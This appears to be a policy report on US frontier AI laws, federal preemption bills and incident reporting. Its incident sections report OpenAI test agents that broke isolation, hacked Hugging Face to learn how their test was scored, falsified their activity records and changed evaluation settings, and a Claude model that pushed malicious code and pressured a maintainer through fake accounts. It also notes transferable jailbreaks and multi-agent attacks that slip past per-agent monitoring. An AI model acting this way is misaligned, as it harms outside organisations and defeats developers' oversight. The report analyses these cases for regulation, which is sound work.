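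The executive order of December 2025 tells the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt state laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that the FCC has never regulated AI developers in this way and probably lacks the authority to override state AI laws. Non-binding FCC guidance would not preempt state laws, though states could choose to recognise it under their equivalence clauses.

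The order's other tools have limits too. It created a litigation task force to challenge state laws, which must base its cases on an existing federal law or a constitutional principle. Withholding federal money can make a state law expensive to keep, but the law stays in force. The White House accord has even less effect on state law, because a promise between companies and the president does not exempt anyone from a statute.

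Implied preemption could still threaten the state laws if Congress passed a frontier AI statute without specifying its effect on them. A developer might argue that state duties obstruct Congress's purpose. Morrison Foerster expects the equivalence clauses to weaken that argument, because a state that accepts federal compliance as compliance with its own law has already removed much of the conflict. The clauses would help less if a court decided that Congress meant to occupy the whole field, and they would not help at all if Congress expressly barred the state laws.

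Federal officials can also stop a state bill without legal power over it. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia failed in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House sent a letter calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator and will join the Senate.

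### Two failed moratoriums and a request to Congress

Congress has twice refused to block state AI laws despite the administration's wishes. In the first half of 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on those laws into a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The second attempt came that November. President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* by Jung (2026) of the think tank TechFreedom. Supporters tried to attach a moratorium to the annual defence bill. Members of Congress told the leaders of both parties in a letter of 26 November that they strongly opposed the moratorium and a planned executive order on the same subject (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). The attempt failed, but Trump signed the order in December.

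By then the administration's interest in frontier safety laws may have weakened. A leaked draft of the order named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but Phillips-Robins and Singer note that the published version does not mention the law.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national AI law. CSIS describes a short document with seven pillars, one of which is a light federal framework that would preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws, including those already in force. The recommendations have no legal effect, and the administration's decision to make them suggests that the December order could not preempt state laws by itself. The same month, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft called the Trump America AI Act. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, it would override at least some state AI laws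 while keeping some state consumer protection powers.

### The federal proposals compared

The proposals made since June 2026 describe in much more detail what federal law would put in place of the state laws or add to them.

| Proposal | Main duties | Regulator | Effect on state frontier laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Transparency, audits and outside verification, plus many measures on other subjects | CAISI | Bars laws specifically regulating AI model development for three years | Discussion draft, never introduced |
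| FRONTIER Act (July) | Published framework, yearly audit and incident reports; licensed verifiers for the biggest companies | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Bars new duties on risk disclosure, outside checks and incident reports, with no end date | Introduced; in committee |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Assessment by independent verifiers; no binding federal safety standards | New Commerce regulator | Does not preempt stronger laws | Backed by Trahan, without her former Republican co-lead |
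| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release; independent verifiers | New Commerce regulator | Does not preempt stronger laws | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Frameworks, incident reports, government safety standards and evaluators inside companies | Commerce Department, including CAISI | A floor | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Assessment by outside evaluators who certify themselves | Commerce Department, which must ask a court to block a model | Displaces all three laws and stops states suspending models | Leaked; Anthropic plans to revise it |

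Other senators have proposed less complete plans. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposes that NIST write enforceable standards and that an independent auditor confirm a model meets them before release (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a framework for testing models before deployment (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)).

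### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, wrote both the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, so the two are easy to confuse. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is marked "discussion draft" and has a blank for the bill number. It covers much more than frontier models. For example, it would make companies disclose mass layoffs related to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and extend a law on sharing information about cyber threats, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

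For frontier developers, the draft would have put CAISI in charge and made it permanent by statute. It would also have let state attorneys general help enforce the federal rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) compared this shared enforcement to the Clean Air Act and argued that several enforcers would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure".

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft's three-year bar could preempt the frontier laws of all three states. The Washington Examiner reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because of its preemption clause.

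Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the parts of the June draft that concerned the Commerce Department, then introduced those parts on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's announcement, carried by Capitol Releases, says they narrowed the preemption. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The July text is a better guide to what Obernolte and Trahan wanted than the June draft, which Newsweek was still discussing in December.

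### What the July bill would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies much from state laws, including the 10^26 threshold and most of the definition of catastrophic risk. But it defines a large frontier developer differently, as one that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. This would cover most of the well-funded start-ups that the states' revenue test leaves out.

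Large developers would publish and follow a framework, as under state law, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for its contents. The developers would also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they had followed the framework.

Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier. The verifier would ask whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh what remained. The process would go like this:

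1. The verifier inspects the company's records, staff and systems and reports at least every six months to both the company and the Under Secretary.
2. Within 14 days, the company explains how it will fix any problems.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those fixes are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.
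5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the model to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

If Birch were big enough, a verifier could report that an afternoon of hacking puzzles was an inadequate test of its model, which no auditor can do under current state law. But each verifier would propose its own benchmarks for the Under Secretary to approve, so two verifiers might disagree about the same model. It is also unclear how often Birch would have to make the recommended changes, because the bill leaves that to future regulations.

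The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

These powers are much stronger than any in the three state laws, but they come with procedural protections that Anthropic did not get in June, when Howard Lutnick restricted Mythos and Fable by letter. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order and offer the developer a hearing, and the developer could challenge it in court. The developer could not normally challenge a provisional order, so a mistaken one might keep a model off the market for weeks.

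The bill would also make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. They could not use export controls for that purpose, but they might still try to use them by citing a different danger, such as foreign espionage.

### What the July bill would leave to the states

The July bill's preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's but has no end date. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. These areas are the core of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

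The bill does not define "new", which could mean either duties that states add after Congress acts or any duty beyond the federal ones. Under the first reading, the three existing state laws could survive. The bill's ban on enforcing such laws, as well as adopting them, supports the second reading, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) also treats the three laws as preempted. If that is right, Illinois's equivalence clause would have no effect, because there would be no state audit requirement for a federal audit to satisfy.

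States would keep laws that apply to businesses generally, laws on how people use AI, rules protecting children and rules for their own purchases. Attorney General Bonta could presumably continue suing OpenAI for public nuisance. State attorneys general could opt in to receive confidential reports and sue for federal penalties, but if the US attorney general sued first over the same violations, they could not sue while that case was pending.

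The clause would have odd effects on California's newest bills. Its ban on outside verification clearly covers the evaluators that AB 1 would place inside companies. The express ban does not obviously cover a cap on computing power, as in SB 27, because a cap is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. California might therefore be able to limit research but not require a safety report. Developers would surely argue that the federal system implicitly overrides a cap, and they might win.

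Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objects to the preemption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Trahan's revised text resolves the first objection by not preempting stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though he and Trahan are still talking.

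### Two stronger bills and a weaker one

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up an explicit licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which fits how officials handled Mythos and GPT-5.6 in June.

The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, which would supply the common limit missing from the state laws. Birch could no longer pass by setting its own limit. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders.

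The draft is the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They call the draft the strongest of the three current bills but criticise its timing, because most of its measures would not start for 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately.

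Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October, is much weaker. It would require outside evaluators but let them certify themselves, without any licence or federal standard. Bullock expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode complains that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm from releasing it.

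The draft would preempt the three state laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. For that reason, Calvin thinks it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. This is hard to reconcile with Dario Amodei's call for a public agency that could block releases. The most likely explanation is that the export-control directive in June gave Anthropic good reason to fear a government that could act without going to court. The draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its rules on company security and on AI systems that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

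### A floor or a ceiling

Supporters of a ceiling argue that a model is the same product in every state, so developers should not have to satisfy several legislatures before offering it. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the July bill, praised its "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" in an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

Supporters of replacing state laws with a federal rule can argue that one state should not decide for the whole country. If California ordered a developer to stop training a model, people in Texas would lose access to it without having had a vote. This is a stronger argument than duplication, because the three state laws are so alike. Federal officials can also use classified information about foreign attackers and have CAISI to test models, while state offices have far fewer resources. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that neither SB 53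 nor the RAISE Act explains how officials should analyse the risk reports that companies send them, and they question whether the states have the expertise to enforce these laws.

Supporters of a floor answer that only the states have passed anything. On 16 September, twenty organisations, from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, sent the Senate a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked for binding government standards and warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Public Citizen's AI policy counsel had already called the June draft "disastrous" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*.

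The floor also has Republican support. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy says the SAFE AI Act leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. CSIS makes a related argument for treating states as test beds, since they have tried several approaches and Congress can now see which ones were workable enough to pass.

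The downside of a federal ceiling depends on what the states would give up and what they would get. Under the July FRONTIER Act, they would give up disclosure duties and one compulsory audit, and the country would get licensed verifiers, minimum requirements for frameworks and a power to stop dangerous models. For safety in 2027, that looks like a good trade. Anthropic's draft would displace the same state laws and offer much less in return.

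The trade looks worse over time because the July bill lets the Under Secretary raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. If dangerous models became much cheaper to train, only Congress could bring them under the law, and states could not fill the gap with disclosure or audit rules of their own. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, made this point about Anthropic's draft, telling Hashim that a law preempting state safety rules should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". The June draft's three-year limit dealt with the problem more directly, because states would have regained their powers if the federal rules became outdated.

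For now, Congress is leaning toward a federal minimum that states can exceed. None of the three leading bills in December would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a "remarkable shift". Jung argued in June that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved. That compromise will be harder to reach in January, when Democrats take control of Congress.

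### What compliance costs

Nobody seems to have published a measured cost of complying with the three state frontier laws, though both sides make claims about it. Phillips-Robins and Singer found no substantial extra burden from New York's law, but they compared legal texts rather than company budgets, and they wrote before Illinois added its audit requirement. Crowell & Moring recommend a single compliance programme, which also suggests that the extra cost is modest.

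Castro, Dascoli and Diebold (2022), in *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, estimated that fifty separate state privacy laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. But those laws would cover businesses of all kinds, many of them small, while the frontier laws' main duties fall on a handful of large companies. They also assumed that every state would pass a privacy law, and only three have passed frontier laws. Their estimate is therefore of little use for judging what a second or third nearly identical safety law costs Google.

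The largest new expense is probably the Illinois audit. If the auditors that companies hire under the White House accord can also do the Illinois audit, the state will add less to companies' costs than its critics fear. A better estimate should be possible after 2028, when the first Illinois audits take place. California's AB 1 could change the estimate before then, because having state evaluators inside a company would take far more of its employees' time than filing the same report in three places.

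## Incident reporting, tested on the agent break-ins of 2026

The state laws and the EU Code of Practice all require developers to report serious incidents involving frontier models to officials. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test, hundreds of the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Only California's act and the EU rules were in force at the time, and it is still unclear whether California's act required OpenAI to report the attack.

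### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three states use the same definition. In New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as in the other two acts, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or altering or copying them without permission, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
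- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The deception clause is the only one that can apply before anyone suffers harm. The clause on catastrophic risk is the hardest to interpret, because a catastrophic risk is defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The clause most naturally means that the harm must reach that size, but a lawyer could argue that smaller harm from the same kind of event is enough.

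Suppose a criminal uses Birch's model to break into a hospital's network, and one patient dies when the equipment fails. Birch would probably not have to report anything, because nobody stole the weights, the model followed its user's instructions, and one death is far short of 50. If the model had broken in against its user's instructions, Birch would have to report the incident as a loss of control.

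Gluck's comparison of the California and New York laws lists loss of property among the results that make a loss of control reportable, but neither statute contains those words. If they did, developers would have to report many more computer break-ins.

The EU rules cover much more. Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. For disruptions of critical infrastructure, ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that reasonable suspicion can be enough to start the reporting period.

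Signatories must also monitor media reports, research papers, incident databases and other sources for incidents, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must give users and other developers a clear way to report problems. The AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, even if they haven't signed the Code, according to draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025).

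### Deadlines, recipients and secrecy

The table follows the legal texts.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief | has enough facts for a reasonable belief | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
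| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | As in California | As in California | No separate deadline |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Optional | Updates every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
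| Officials may pass it to | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | As in California | Subject to the AI Act's confidentiality rules |
| First anonymised yearly report | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | None in the Code |

California's reporting period starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company might investigate for a week before deciding it has one. New York State Legislature's *Reporting* (2026) leaves less room for this delay, because its 72-hour period can start when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Illinois uses the same test and also requires developers to report directly to the attorney general, who can sue them. Illinois Senate Democrats give the same deadlines in their announcement of the signed act.

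An incident report to a state can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain statement of what happened, and the reporting forms also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can use the forms too, but state officials are only required to review reports from developers. A victim such as Hugging Face could therefore report an attack without any assurance that someone would read the report.

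The reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states. California's first yearly report to the legislature and the governor is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York is still setting up its system. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the state opened a portal on 10 November where large developers must register by the start of January. The European Commission has published a standard form for reporting serious incidents, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

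### The break-ins

On 8 July, OpenAI began an experiment to measure how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working through a task on its own, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of them made contact anyway. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

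About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended the next day. They seem to have been trying to learn how OpenAI's software scored the test, more than to steal the answers. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack fell outside their assigned task, but joined in anyway. Hugging Face's forensic team later reconstructed about 17,600 hostile actions from its logs. No death or injury is known, and nobody has publicly estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion.

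By 22 July it was public knowledge that the intruders had come from an OpenAI evaluation. Most were instances of an unreleased OpenAI research model, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026).

Other companies then disclosed their own incidents. Meta disclosed a testing incident in early August. Mascellino reports that by the end of September, Anthropic had described four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation during evaluations.

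The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar problem in July. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

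### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

In California the answer depends on the deception clause, since the rest of the definition requires injury or, on the natural reading, a catastrophe.

The clause arguably applied. The agents researched ways to falsify records of their own activity, and METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. OpenAI had designed the experiment to measure hacking, not deceit, so the exception for evaluations may not apply. The agents also carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and acted outside their developer's control, which are two of the behaviours listed in the definition of catastrophic risk.

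OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which is neither a control nor a monitor. The deception must also demonstrate a materially greater risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI has a better argument that breaking into a company for clues about a test falls far short of that threshold. A critic could reply that agents with the same abilities and a different goal might have attacked a power company.

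A cautious lawyer would probably have advised OpenAI to report the break-in, but if it didn't, a court might well have sided with the company. Pho reported that SB 53 did not cover the break-in, while Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan considers this unclear.

A later episode may fit the clause better because the agents interfered with their own developer's systems rather than an outside company's. METR left it out of its inquiry, but Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that on 19 July five agents ran commands on the company's research computers and changed evaluation settings. The state would still have to show deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk.

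The next table illustrates a hypothetical case in which OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack on 13 July and all four regimes were in force.

| Regime | In force in July 2026? | Was the attack reportable? | Deadline | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Disputed | 28 July | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | No | Disputed, and the unreleased model may fall outside the act | 16 July | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
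| Illinois | No | Disputed | 16 July | Emergency agency and attorney general |
| EU Code | Yes | Probably, unless the AI Act's research exemption applies | 18 July | AI Office |

New York's act covers only models with some link to the state, so OpenAI might not have to report even a serious incident to New York if it involved an unreleased model built in California and run in data centres outside New York. This could be a significant gap, because developers often run their most capable models internally for some time before releasing them. Illinois's reporting clause does not require a link to the state.

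The EU case is stronger because OpenAI signed the Code, and an attack by hundreds of agents on another company looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this exemption covers tests like OpenAI's. That argument has weaknesses. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which this arguably became once the agents reached a real company. OpenAI had also already given one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, to selected partners. And the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to assessing and reducing risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release.

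No public record shows whether OpenAI filed a report in California or Brussels. If California's yearly report lists no incidents for 2026, either nobody reported the year's best-known AI break-in or officials decided it did not qualify. If it lists any, the anonymised figures may not reveal whether OpenAI's was among them.

### What followed

The fullest public account came from an inquiry that no law required. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate on its premises. They spent six days there between late July and mid-August and published their findings on 26 August. The roughly 1,300 transcripts they had contained far too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

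OpenAI set the dates that the inquiry covered and could remove any non-public information from the result, except the scope and terms of the work. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. METR says it noted in the text any removal that was important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its drafting and editing. This admission is unusually candid, and it is a good argument for also having investigators who don't need a company's invitation.

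METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. Investigators would examine, for example, whether particular training runs had reinforced the bad behaviour, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests narrower early ones to establish basic facts. None of the three states asks for this information on its reporting form, and the reporting sections of their laws give officials no right to inspect a developer's records.

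California's attorney general has investigative powers, and Bonta used a subpoena before he sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and alleged deception. Both the subpoena and the suit came long after SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline, if the law required a report.

The European Commission has moved more slowly. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models only on 2 August, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, so it may not be able to fine OpenAI for failing to report in July, even if the duty to report applied.

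### Near misses and incidents during testing

The year's break-ins mostly happened during tests, and none is known to have injured anyone. State law handles such cases badly. It would clearly cover a model that escaped during a test and killed somebody, but without an injury, a developer has to report only if its model deceived the developer itself. In the British test, Mythos 5 deceived an outside software maintainer, so that requirement would not apply, even though Anthropic regarded the dishonesty as severe.

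The same is true of many harms outside the laboratory. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites a $25.6 million financial scam and the accidental deletion of all of a company's code among its examples. Neither would normally count as a critical safety incident in any of the three states. If an AI system killed more than 50 people, officials would almost certainly learn of it without a report. The report would still supply details, but a reporting law is most useful for events that officials would otherwise miss.

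Aviation shows what a broader system could look like. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential scheme through which American pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and close calls. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't punish an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Pilots can trust NASA more easily because it doesn't regulate them.

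A developer currently has less reason to be open. If OpenAI had told California that the attack was a critical safety incident, it would have put a damaging label on its own conduct in a document that officials could pass to the attorney general. The EU Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The reporting sections of the state acts contain no such assurance, and adding one would have little downside.

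The main argument for a narrow definition is that a broad one could give officials more reports than they can handle. Models misbehave constantly in tests, often because researchers are trying to make them. For this reason, the expert report that Newsom commissioned advised starting with a narrow definition. But the White House accord's clause on unintended hacking suggests a workable middle course. A law could require a short report whenever a model gets into an outside organisation's systems without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. This would have covered the Hugging Face break-in and all four of Anthropic's cases, without requiring a report on every odd laboratory result.

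New York might be able to do something like this by regulation. The state's office could arguably use the rulemaking clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), to require separate reports on near misses, though the clause does not let it rewrite the statutory definition of a critical safety incident. Developers might challenge such a rule by arguing that the legislature had already decided which incidents they must report.

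More reports would make it more important to decide which to read first. Ziosi and colleagues, in their Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, list the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also want officials to learn enough about serious incidents. The two aims conflict if every report gets the same treatment, because a wider reporting duty brings in more trivial material.

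One way to reconcile them would be to sort reports by urgency before severity. An official reading about the Hugging Face attack on 13 July would first need to know whether the agents were still running, whether they had reached other companies and whether anyone else used the same model. The lack of injuries would be a poor reason to handle that report last. The current forms have no specific questions about any of this, although a developer could mention it in its short statement.

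Triage also depends on good records. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, the information that shows how an incident developed is often scattered, and companies may overwrite it before they know they need it. Signatories of the EU Code therefore have to keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong. The data in METR's inquiry, for example, lacked a small part of the agents' activity, and the agents had falsified some of the rest. California requires large developers to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but its reporting section does not say which records they must keep.

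### Sharing reports between states

California and Illinois may send an incident report to their own legislatures and governors, to the federal government and to appropriate state agencies. The last phrase most naturally means agencies of the same state, so neither state has clear authority to send a report to the other or to New York. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include other states.

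Narayan proposes that New York use this power through an existing platform for financial regulators, which could give states a secure channel for confidential frontier AI reports. The idea suits New York because its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services. State financial regulators already exchange confidential information about lenders and payment companies that operate in many states, so New York would not have to build a new system. It would not have to wait for a new law either, because its office has express authority to consider rules on "sharing plans and protocols".

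California and Illinois would gain fairly little from shared incident reports. They define critical safety incidents exactly as New York does, so a developer that has to report to New York will normally have to report to them too. Sharing would help them mainly when a company had told one state more than another, or had met New York's 72-hour deadline but not yet reported to California, which allows 15 days. The other 47 states would gain more, because they have no frontier law and might otherwise not learn of an attack on a hospital or water company within their borders.

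The regular summaries of risks from models that developers use internally may be the more valuable documents. Narayan worries that these models can be more advanced than the public ones and sometimes have fewer safeguards, as OpenAI's did in July. New York may share these summaries with other governments, but the clauses that let California and Illinois pass on incident reports do not mention the summaries.

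The platform would not solve the legal problems in the state that receives a report. New York can exempt a report from its own public records law, but not from another state's. If New York sent a report to Texas, a journalist there could request it under Texas law, and officials would need a ground in that law to refuse. New York could ask for a confidentiality agreement first, but an agreement between agencies doesn't necessarily override a public records statute.

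The natural recipients in California and Illinois are also emergency agencies, which may have no access to a system built for bank supervisors. Each additional recipient gives hackers another place to steal a description of a model's weaknesses, so New York would do better to send most states a short warning and send the full report only to those that need it.

Reports would mostly flow in one direction until California and Illinois amended their laws to name other states' agencies as permitted recipients. Meanwhile, California could send a report to a federal agency and ask it to inform the other states, though SB 53 could not require that agency to do so.

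## Responding to an incident that affects several AI systems

The state reporting rules treat an incident as one developer's problem. But hospitals, banks and airlines can all buy services built on the same few frontier models, so one fault could disrupt many of them on the same day. A multi-system incident involves several models, agents, companies or dependent services at once. Responding to one requires someone who can see its full extent and someone with the power to stop it. In the United States, different offices hold some of the necessary powers, and no one holds the others.

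### Four ways for AI systems to fail together

Many services can depend on the same AI model. If its developer releases a faulty update, a hospital's booking assistant and a bank's fraud checker could both start failing within the hour, even though neither organisation has changed anything.

Many agents can also act together, as about 700 did in the July attack on Hugging Face. For example, one agent finds a password, another tries it and another copies the files. Software that watches each agent separately may miss the attack because no single agent has to do anything dramatic.

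Models from different companies can share a weakness. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues found strings of text that bypassed the safety training of small open models. Many of them also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, but they rarely worked on Anthropic's Claude.

A failure can also spread through services that depend on one another. In November 2026 a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking at other large American banks, as Hanson (2026) reports in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*. A faulty AI agent in one bank's payment system could disrupt other banks in the same way.

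Who can stop the harm depends on how the incident came to affect several systems. If a developer released a bad update, it can withdraw it. If several companies' models share a weakness, each company has to repair its own model, and the first to announce a repair may show criminals how to attack the others. If a failure has spread through dependent services, the developer's customers' customers may still have problems after the developer has fixed its model.

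### Why a shared cause matters

Suppose five hospitals each use a booking service that has a 0.01 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail on the same day is 0.01^5, or 10^-10, which is about once in 27 million years.

Now suppose all five services run on one model, which has a 0.001 chance each day of a fault that stops them all. They will fail together about once every 1,000 days, or a little less than every three years. The shared fault has made a joint failure ten million times as likely.

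Each hospital's own records would hardly show the danger, because the shared fault raises a service's daily chance of failure only from 1% to about 1.1%. A hospital would see its service fail on about eleven days in a thousand instead of ten. An inspector who visited the five hospitals one at a time would find each service fairly reliable.

A backup helps only if it doesn't have the same fault. If one hospital moves to an unrelated model with its own 0.01 chance of failing, all five will fail together about once every 100,000 days (0.001 × 0.01), or 270 years. But models from different companies may be less independent than they look. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

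### Who holds which power

The table shows who can act at each step of a response in December 2026.

| Step | Companies | States | Federal agencies | EU | What nobody has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitor their own models | Receive developers' reports | Watch for cyberattacks; AI reporting system still in design | Receives developers' reports | Combine weak signals from several companies |
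| Declaring severity | Grade their own incidents | No scale in the frontier acts | Agree a level for cyber incidents | Deadlines vary with the harm | Apply one scale to all AI incidents |
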